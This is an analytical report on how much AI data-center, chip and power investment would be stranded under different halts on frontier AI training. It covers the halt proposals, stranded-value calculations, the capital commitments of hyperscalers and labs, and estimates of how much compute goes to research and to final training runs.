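# Stranded AI data-center, chip and power investment under a halt on frontier training

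## What would a training halt stop, and when is an investment stranded?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on specialized chips, data centers and power supply. They use some of this equipment to answer customers' requests and the rest to help build the next generation of models. During 2026, a number of people inside and outside the industry asked governments for the means to slow or stop this development. A binding halt would leave the equipment intact but end one of the uses its owners bought it for. How much value the owners would lose depends on what the law forbids and what else the equipment can do.

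### How AI companies use their chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. In pretraining, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. In post-training, the developer refines the result, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Frontier training means building or improving the most capable models by either method. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

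Research compute includes the computing developers use for experiments and for generating artificial data, as well as for the final training run. It differs from inference in its purpose. When a model writes a thousand solutions to a programming problem so that its successor can learn from the good ones, the chips do much the same work as they do for a paying customer, but the computing counts as research. A regulator would therefore have to find out who uses the output. For this reason, *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders and not to train on their own customers' data.

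Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training connects thousands of accelerators into a single machine and, with 2025 methods, needs much faster links between them than inference does. The costly network inside a training cluster is therefore probably harder to repurpose than the chips.

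Several kinds of companies have money in this equipment. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and rent much of their computing power. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta), build their own data centers. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer firms that mainly rent out accelerators. Among chipmakers, Nvidia designs most accelerators and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. Alphabet belongs to several of these groups because it owns the lab Google DeepMind, sells cloud computing and designs the TPU.

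### Three kinds of halt

A narrow halt bans training runs above a set size but allows smaller runs, experiments and inference. A research halt bans nearly all computing that makes models more capable but lets companies keep serving the models they have. A construction halt also stops or caps new AI chips and data centers.

| Could the owner still ... | Narrow halt | Research halt | Construction halt |
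|---|---|---|---|
| serve existing models to customers? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| use the chips for work other than AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| run experiments and small training runs? | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| train a frontier model? | No | No | No |
| install new chips and open new data centers? | Yes | Yes | No, or only up to a cap |

The effect of a narrow halt depends on which computing the law counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that experts disagree on whether a limit should cover only pretraining or also the computing used for post-training and inference. If it covered only pretraining, a lab could move a whole cluster to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models.

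A narrow halt might also widen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times the limit today. They conclude that a limit on the size of training runs fails unless governments also restrict research. An investor who believed them would treat a narrow halt as a likely first step toward a broader one.

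Under a research halt, whether an investment is stranded would depend on demand for inference. In the strictest version the AI Futures Project describes, companies would have to idle any computing they could not use to serve outside customers. A construction halt would hurt the owners of unfinished sites and chip factories most. It could help owners of working accelerators, because fewer new and better ones would compete with theirs.

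### Who has proposed what

Most of the prominent proposals stop short of all three. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes the passage at length but disputes its premise. Anthropic wanted any slowdown to be coordinated and verifiable by outsiders. It warned that a company slowing down alone might reduce safety if less cautious rivals continued, The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found little detail beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range missiles,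 and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of a slowdown.

A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

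In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each lab with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." OpenAI had argued for a different approach in June, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, but had moved closer to Amodei's position by September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favorably to the essay, as did Elon Musk of SpaceX. Karpf (2026) reported both reactions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, least of all a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

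In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." His outline for legislation includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). It also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

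Waiting periods and delayed training runs should strand very little investment. A waiting period restricts which models may help researchers, but every chip can keep running. A lab can also continue its other research while a training run is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model somewhat understated the effect.

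Academic and policy papers have proposed narrow halts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments would use to block training runs above a critical size, either by controlling who can obtain the hardware or by regulating how operators configure it.

The AI Futures Project lists four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary research halt in which companies devote all their computing to outside customers. A softer version reserves at least 70% of computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The other two options limit labs' behavior more than their hardware. One would let labs automate their research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. The other would require labs to keep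 their estimated risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. By December, Lifland favored pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. The deals he would accept include the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

That treaty is the most detailed plan for a halt, and its legal definitions would matter a lot to chip owners. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only listed methods. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two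 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP; on the same assumptions, 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. Permitted training could hardly fill a large cluster, because inspectors would have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP. The treaty would also halt research into better general-purpose training methods, with possible exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

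Existing models could keep running, and large data centers could stay in place under private ownership. But within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors could slow the links between chips to rule out training, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Member countries would normally approve sales among themselves and refuse sales to anyone else. Owners would need permission to salvage or resell parts from retired chips. These restrictions would lower the resale price of used accelerators.

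Chip factories could keep producing under supervision, but the coalition's governing council could cap yearly output at roughly the replacement of old chips plus modest growth. The cap is partly meant to prevent a compute overhang, a stock of unused capacity that someone could suddenly use for training. With this cap, the treaty becomes a construction halt. Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips altogether but decided against it because the chips could do good in permitted uses. They accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

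So the proposals with the most powerful backers would strand the least investment, and those that would strand a great deal come from small research organizations. The larger losses matter mainly if governments change their views, perhaps after a serious accident.

### What makes an asset stranded

A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its expected life because the law, technology or demand has changed. In the 1990s, when American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sought compensation for "stranded costs", the money they had put into power stations and could no longer recover at market prices. In 2011 the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a London think tank, applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels. It compared the carbon in the world's known reserves with the amount that people could still emit while keeping warming below two degrees,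 and found that most of the reserves would have to stay in the ground, although investors had been valuing companies as if they could sell all their reserves.

The comparison with AI holds only up to a point. A coal seam has few uses besides burning, and a coal-fired power station can run for decades. An accelerator can switch from training to inference, and, as Scher and colleagues observe, typically serves for only a few years. Much of its value would vanish soon in any case. A fair measure of stranding has to leave out that ordinary loss and give credit for the other uses:

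*Stranded value = value without the halt − value in the best use that the law still allows*

Each value here is the income the owner can expect from the asset after running costs, with later years discounted. "Best use" includes selling or scrapping the asset. The measure excludes the price the owner paid, the asset's value in the owner's accounts, and the profits on future models that would never be trained.

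Suppose a lab owns 10,000 H100s that are a year old and have three years of service left. The chips cost about $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The remaining figures, in millions of dollars, are invented for illustration, with a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Use of the cluster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research, without a halt | 100 | 80 | 60 | 202 |
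| Serving existing models, after 10 spent on conversion | 70 | 56 | 42 | 131 |
| Immediate sale to a weather-forecasting center | | | | 90 |

A lab has no customers for its own experiments, so its income without a halt here means the rent, net of power and staff, that another company would pay for the same machines. Under a halt, the best lawful use is serving existing models, and the stranded value is 202 − 131 = $71 million, or 35% of the value without a halt. Putting the loss at the purchase price of $310 million would overstate it more than fourfold. If so many other labs turned to inference that income from it fell by 70% instead of 30%, the lab would do better to sell the machines, and the stranded value would rise to $112 million. A halt that ended after one year would cost the lab about $37 million, if it could switch back to training for free.

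The drop in market price when a halt is announced can understate the loss. If investors had already put the chance of a halt at 20%, the cluster's price would already reflect a fifth of the loss, and the announcement would lower it by about $57 million rather than $71 million.

### Money already spent, and money that changes hands

The $310 million in the example is a sunk cost because the lab cannot get it back whatever it decides. The lab can still avoid some planned spending. Suppose it has ordered a second cluster at the same price and paid a nonrefundable deposit of $62 million. The halt begins before delivery, and the new cluster would now be worth $200 million for inference. The lab should cancel, because completing the purchase would cost another $248 million. Canceling loses $62 million, while completing the order would lose $110 million in total. If the cluster were still worth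 $260 million, the lab should complete the purchase. The deposit does not affect the choice because the lab loses it either way.

The sums companies have announced for future years are therefore a poor guide to how much a halt would strand. Companies can redirect money they have not yet spent, unless a contract binds them. Purchase commitments oblige a firm to buy equipment, energy or computing later, and under a take-or-pay contract a customer owes the fee even if it uses nothing. That fee is effectively already spent for the customer, but if the data center has not been built, the steel and labor it would have needed are still available to the economy for other uses.

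The $62 million deposit that the lab lost is a transfer, because the chipmaker has the money and can offer the chips to another buyer. Resources are lost when equipment that took labor and materials to make sits idle or does less valuable work. The $71 million loss in the example could include both a transfer and lost resources. If the cluster ran at full capacity but earned less because a glut of computing had lowered prices, part of the lab's loss would go to its customers as savings. If a third of the chips sat idle for lack of customers, nobody would gain from the missing computing, although the unused electricity could go elsewhere.

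Contracts determine who bears the loss. A lab that rents chips from a neocloud under a take-or-pay contract bears it if the lab keeps paying while the chips sit idle. If the lab defaults, the loss falls on the neocloud and its lenders. The same amount of computing is wasted either way, but the financial consequences can differ a great deal. A neocloud that has borrowed against one large contract can fail when its tenant stops paying, even if a new tenant moves into the same building a month later at a lower rent.

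## How much has been spent and promised on AI computing?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent over $210 billion on servers, buildings, power equipment and other long-lived assets (capital expenditure). They spent about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and about $250 billion in all of 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up their results every quarter, puts their all-time capital expenditure at over $2 trillion, about 25% of it from the first nine months of 2026.

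| Capital expenditure, in billions of dollars | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's quarterly figure here is the total minus the other three companies' figures. The October plans imply that the four will spend another $205–225 billion between October and December. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet alone would need to spend $63–73 billion. The plans are not binding, and Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

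The companies have so far described their 2027 spending plans to investors without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in total, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". If a halt began early in 2027, the companies would be building faster than ever, but most of that trillion would still be unspent.

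The table leaves out several large builders. Oracle planned to spend about $50 billion in its fiscal year ending in May 2026. In China, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Both plans are dated and give only a sense of scale. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips on which Anthropic can use up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 under a series of contracts (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Neoclouds and specialized developers also invest, often with a hyperscaler or a lab as their tenant.

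### How much of the money is for AI

Amazon's total is the least reliable guide to AI spending, because the company also runs a huge retail business. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion plan is largely for AI data centers but also covers robots, chips and satellites. In the third quarter, the cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent, or 65%.

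AWS does much more than AI. It also stores files, runs databases and hosts websites. The companies' headline figures do not separate this ordinary computing from AI, and the distinction is not always clear. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of the ordinary services. Alphabet put the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capital expenditure into technical infrastructure to support AI, but that includes AI features in its search engine and advertising business. Meta likewise uses accelerators to rank posts and choose advertisements.

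Excluding everything Amazon spent outside AWS, the four companies spent about $182 billion in the quarter. If a fifth of that went to ordinary computing (an assumption, since the companies do not publish the share), about $146 billion went to AI, or 70% of the full quarterly total. At the same ratio, the four companies would spend a little over $500 billion on AI in 2026. That is a rough ceiling on the sum a training halt would put at risk, because only part of this equipment is used to develop new models.

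### Installed, under construction and promised

If frontier training were halted, some of the companies' money would be in running machines, some in half-built data centers that the owner could finish, redesign or abandon, and some in equipment on order. Capital expenditure figures combine the first two.

Alphabet spent about $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that bought servers that now handle users' requests, and some paid for data centers that have yet to open. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. If the same split applied to all $51.4 billion it spent that quarter, the amounts would be about $33 billion and $18 billion. The distinction matters for stranding because Alphabet generally depreciates servers over six years, but parts of its data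 centers over up to 40.

Unfinished sites probably contain a higher proportion of buildings and power equipment than the 65/35 split suggests. Builders need the shell and the electricity connection before they can install accelerators, and they have little reason to buy expensive chips that would sit in a warehouse. A company that stopped work halfway would then have spent most of its money on the parts that are hardest to move.

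Some companies' capital expenditure includes little of the cost of unfinished sites they will use. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has agreed to provide a fifth of the money and then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Many of the sites now under construction also have customers waiting. AWS has sold most of its larger allocations of capacity for 2027 and a sizable share for 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s $220 Billion 2026 Spending Plan Still Leaves AWS Demand Unmet* (2026).

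The third stage is by far the largest. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, more than four and a half times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), citing the company's quarterly report, shows that these contracts cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, which have little to do with AI training. Some of the equipment is inventory for TPU systems that Alphabet sells to other companies.

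On its earnings call, Alphabet also reported $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". Its quarterly report lists $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that have not yet started, leaving about $21 billion for the other obligations. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for data centers and power equipment belonging to other companies. It would pay only if the tenants failed to, so the guarantees cost little in normal times, but a halt is one of the few events that could make many tenants default at once.

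None of these sums measures a loss. If a halt reduced the value of Alphabet's $924 billion of orders by 30% and Alphabet could not cancel any of them, it would lose about $277 billion. If it could cancel some, it would lose less, though its suppliers might lose more.

### Anthropic's $900 billion

Labs have made promises on a similar scale but own very little, because the chips and buildings belong, or will belong, to other companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, about as much as Amazon spends in half a day. By the end of June, it had also signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

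These numbers became public through Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. An American company must file this form before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank, so journalists and analysts had to add up the parts themselves, and they differed on which parts to include.

The widest count of Anthropic's commitments is $832 billion. It combines about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments at June 30, $321.4 billion of leases, and about $245 billion of agreements signed or amended after June. These categories overlap, so the true sum was lower, which is consistent with the "roughly $800b" in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

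Forlini calculated its range of $542–567 billion differently, adding $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 to an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031. The range therefore omits much of what Anthropic had signed but includes an estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its own table of obligations. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to the last day of 2025. That conflicts with the rest of the filing, where purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started total at most $105 billion at the end of 2025. Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives an even earlier figure of $518 billion, from September, before the filing was public.

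On November 2, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases totaling $895.4 billion, "substantially all" for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A second amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best single figure, though including the TPU estimate would bring it to just over $1 trillion.

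In the table below, the minimum payments to the three cloud companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the other two rows come from Forlini.

| Anthropic's largest known commitments | Billions of dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud hosting | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon, cloud computing | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
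| Microsoft, cloud computing | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX, use of Nvidia chips | up to 120.5 | through 2029 |
| "Anthropic Direct", leased computing in dedicated data centers | 125.2, before interest | five-year leases |

These rows add up to about $522 billion. The remaining $380 billion or so presumably includes many of the long leases on buildings and power. Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though the cloud companies must first deliver it.

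The payments run for almost two decades. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are about as large as Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. In that quarter, it took in $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. The share offering that closed on November 20 was worth about $93.5 billion at the price Anthropic (2026) announced. That would cover the first year of commitments but only about a tenth of the total.

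Amodei has explained why a lab would sign such contracts. Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He says the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. How Anthropic would fare under a halt depends partly on whether customers kept paying for existing models, which a growth forecast may not account for.

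If training were halted, the order in which Anthropic makes its commitments would matter as much as their size. Its stated strategy is to secure buildings and power early and put off larger purchases of accelerators. It usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months before the machines are available. Its equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom run for five years, while some arrangements for dedicated power and data centers run for 20. A halt in 2027 would therefore come before Anthropic had chosen many of the chips it expects to use in the 2030s, and it could decline to order them, but its power contracts would already be in force. Some of those contracts require Anthropic to pay for fuel with no cap on the price.

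OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total included both signed contracts, such as an agreement to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and looser plans, such as a letter of intent with Nvidia. By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing through 2030, CNBC reported. The two figures cover different periods, and neither shows the minimum OpenAI must pay, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion. They are also out of date, given that Anthropic's commitments grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. OpenAI's binding total could be higher or lower than either figure.

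### The same dollar in several accounts

Alphabet's purchase commitments, Anthropic's commitments and the $578 billion that customers have promised to Amazon add up to $2.4 trillion. That total does not represent $2.4 trillion of assets, because it counts some of the same computing more than once.

Anthropic counts the $110 billion minimum in its contract with Amazon as a commitment. Amazon counts the same promise in its backlog, the money customers have agreed to pay for services it has yet to provide. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) puts that backlog at $578 billion, most of it for AWS, and Sean calculates that Anthropic accounts for about 19%. To provide the service, Amazon must buy chips and build data centers, which it counts as capital expenditure.

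Adding up reported AI computing commitments can count the same money more than once. Suppose a lab promises to pay a cloud company $10 billion over five years. The cloud company orders $7 billion of chips and buildings to serve the lab, and expects the other $3 billion to cover electricity, staff and profit. Before anything arrives, the lab reports $10 billion of commitments, while the cloud company reports $10 billion of backlog and $7 billion of purchase commitments. Adding all three gives $27 billion, but the physical investment is only $7 billion. As the equipment arrives, that $7 billion moves from the cloud company's purchase commitments into its capital expenditure, so adding this year's spending to last year's commitments counts it again. If a halt cut the value of the chips and buildings in half, the stranded value would be $3.5 billion.

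Leasing gives more firms a financial stake in the same equipment. The research group Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind one part of Anthropic's expansion. Roughly $35 billion of it pays for TPU systems, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. Separate loans pay for five data centers from the developer Fluidstack. A single rack of TPUs can thus underlie three real claims, each of which matters to the firm that holds it: Anthropic's lease, a lender's loan and Broadcom's promise of support.

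Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. When Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over a decade, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon had already invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When Anthropic uses this money to pay its Amazon cloud bill, Amazon's investment becomes Amazon's revenue. Similarly, $16.8 billion of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

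The safest way to estimate stranded assets is to count each chip and building once, in the accounts of the company that owns it. On that basis, the starting point for 2026 is the roughly $500 billion that the four largest builders are spending on AI, plus whatever Oracle, SpaceX, the neoclouds, the independent developers and Chinese companies add. The count should also include equipment from earlier years at its present value, but not orders for equipment that nobody has started to build.

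## What share of AI chips is used for training?

About 30% of the world's AI computing probably goes into making models more capable, and only about 4% into the final training runs that a narrow halt would ban. Both figures are rough because no company publishes a full account of how it uses its chips. They depend on how many chips the leading labs use, how the labs divide those chips between research and serving customers, and what share of research computing goes into final runs.

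### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had available in December 2025, whoever owned it. A list of chip owners would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed no newer estimates in late November 2026. Epoch gives each true figure a 90% chance of lying within the range shown.

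| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.13 | about 5.2–7.5 |

The range for the total assumes that the five errors are independent of one another.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the number of chips each company uses. OpenAI's total is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch divides that power among Nvidia's chip generations in proportion to Nvidia's sales, allowing a few months for installation, and arrives at roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. As a check, Epoch also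 divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million.

The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips.

Google and Meta own their chips but use many of them for work outside their frontier AI labs. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, and DeepMind may have had 46% of those. The 46% figure is based on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's AI computing serves its cloud business, and on guesses about how much of each half runs or develops DeepMind's models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab has a third to four-fifths of the company's running chips,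 a range it calls "pretty rough".

The five developers' share of the world's capacity depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some were still in warehouses or awaiting installation. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the share was 51%. Epoch concluded that the five probably had less than half. A long delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips, so the share is unlikely to be far above half.

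Smaller developers use some of the rest, as do companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Recommendation systems, video generation, biology and robotics also need AI chips.

### Research and customers

Labs disclose spending more often than chip counts, so estimates of the split between research and inference rely mostly on computing bills. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also compiled spending for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from press reports and stock-market filings. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes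 to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third | over 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
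| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

A developer with few customers naturally spends most of its computing budget on research. More surprisingly, the share of Anthropic's computing that served customers seems to have fallen from 40% in 2025 to under a third in the first half of 2026, even though its revenue in those six months was about three and a half times its revenue in all of 2025. The two shares may not be fully comparable, since the 2025 split comes from press reports and the 2026 split from the company's accounts.

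Spending is also an imperfect measure of how chips are used, because a dollar buys the same capacity for research as for inference only if the machines cost the same. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company's filing omits how much text Anthropic's models process for customers and how much of its contracted capacity is delivered or in use. Outsiders could use those numbers to check the split between research and inference.

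Google's research budget is weak evidence that DeepMind had about 1 million H100-equivalents for research, or a little over 60% of its total. Meta and SpaceXAI have published no comparable split. For the five developers together, 60% seems a reasonable central guess, with a range of 50% to 70%.

The total for OpenAI probably leaves out the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them would raise the total, perhaps by as much as 25%, and lower the share used for research, but it would not change the amount of research computing.

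### How much of the research is final training

Most research computing goes to running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that labs never release. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing but only about $500 million on the final training runs for its released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

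Denain and Wu then looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each released model, they divided an estimate of the FLOP used in training by the speed the chips would realistically reach to get the number of chip-hours. They priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. Final runs came to 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

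MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, the share falls to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, and the only one at the frontier supplied data for 2024. Still, the low shares make sense because the labs' fleets have become so large. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Chips equivalent to Anthropic's December 2025 fleet, running at a quarter of their peak speed, would take about four days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

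The same figure shows how much the legal limit matters. A narrow halt set at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of those models.

### How much computing each halt would displace

A research halt would also cover developers outside the leading five, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. There are no good data on how much of the remaining computing goes to model research, so the 5% to 20% in the table is an assumption. MiniMax and Z.ai add little to that share, because their combined research budgets would be enough to rent only about 32,000 H100s at $2 an hour each.

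| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers' share of running chips | 33% | 38% | 51% |
| Research share of their computing | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Research share of everyone else's computing | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **Displaced by a research halt** | **20%** | **29%** | **46%** |
| Final runs as a share of research | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| **Displaced by a narrow halt** | **2%** | **4%** | **10%** |

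In the central case, the five developers' research uses 38% × 60% = 23% of the world's running chips, and everyone else's uses 62% × 10% = 6%. The total is 29%, or about 4.7 million of 16 million H100-equivalents. Final runs use 15% of those chips, or about 0.7 million. The low and high columns assume that every input is wrong in the same direction, so the true values are probably closer to the central case.

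These chips would no longer be needed for their current work, though owners could put many of them to other uses. The four largest builders are spending roughly $500 billion on AI in 2026. If that spending were divided in the same way, a research halt would displace about $145 billion of it and a narrow halt about $22 billion.

For a research halt, the result depends most on the five developers' share of the world's chips and the amount of research done elsewhere. Varying either one alone moves the result from about 26% to 35% or 36%. The research share inside the labs matters slightly less. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If other developers are similar, exempting safety work would at present lower the central figure only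 from 29% to 27%.

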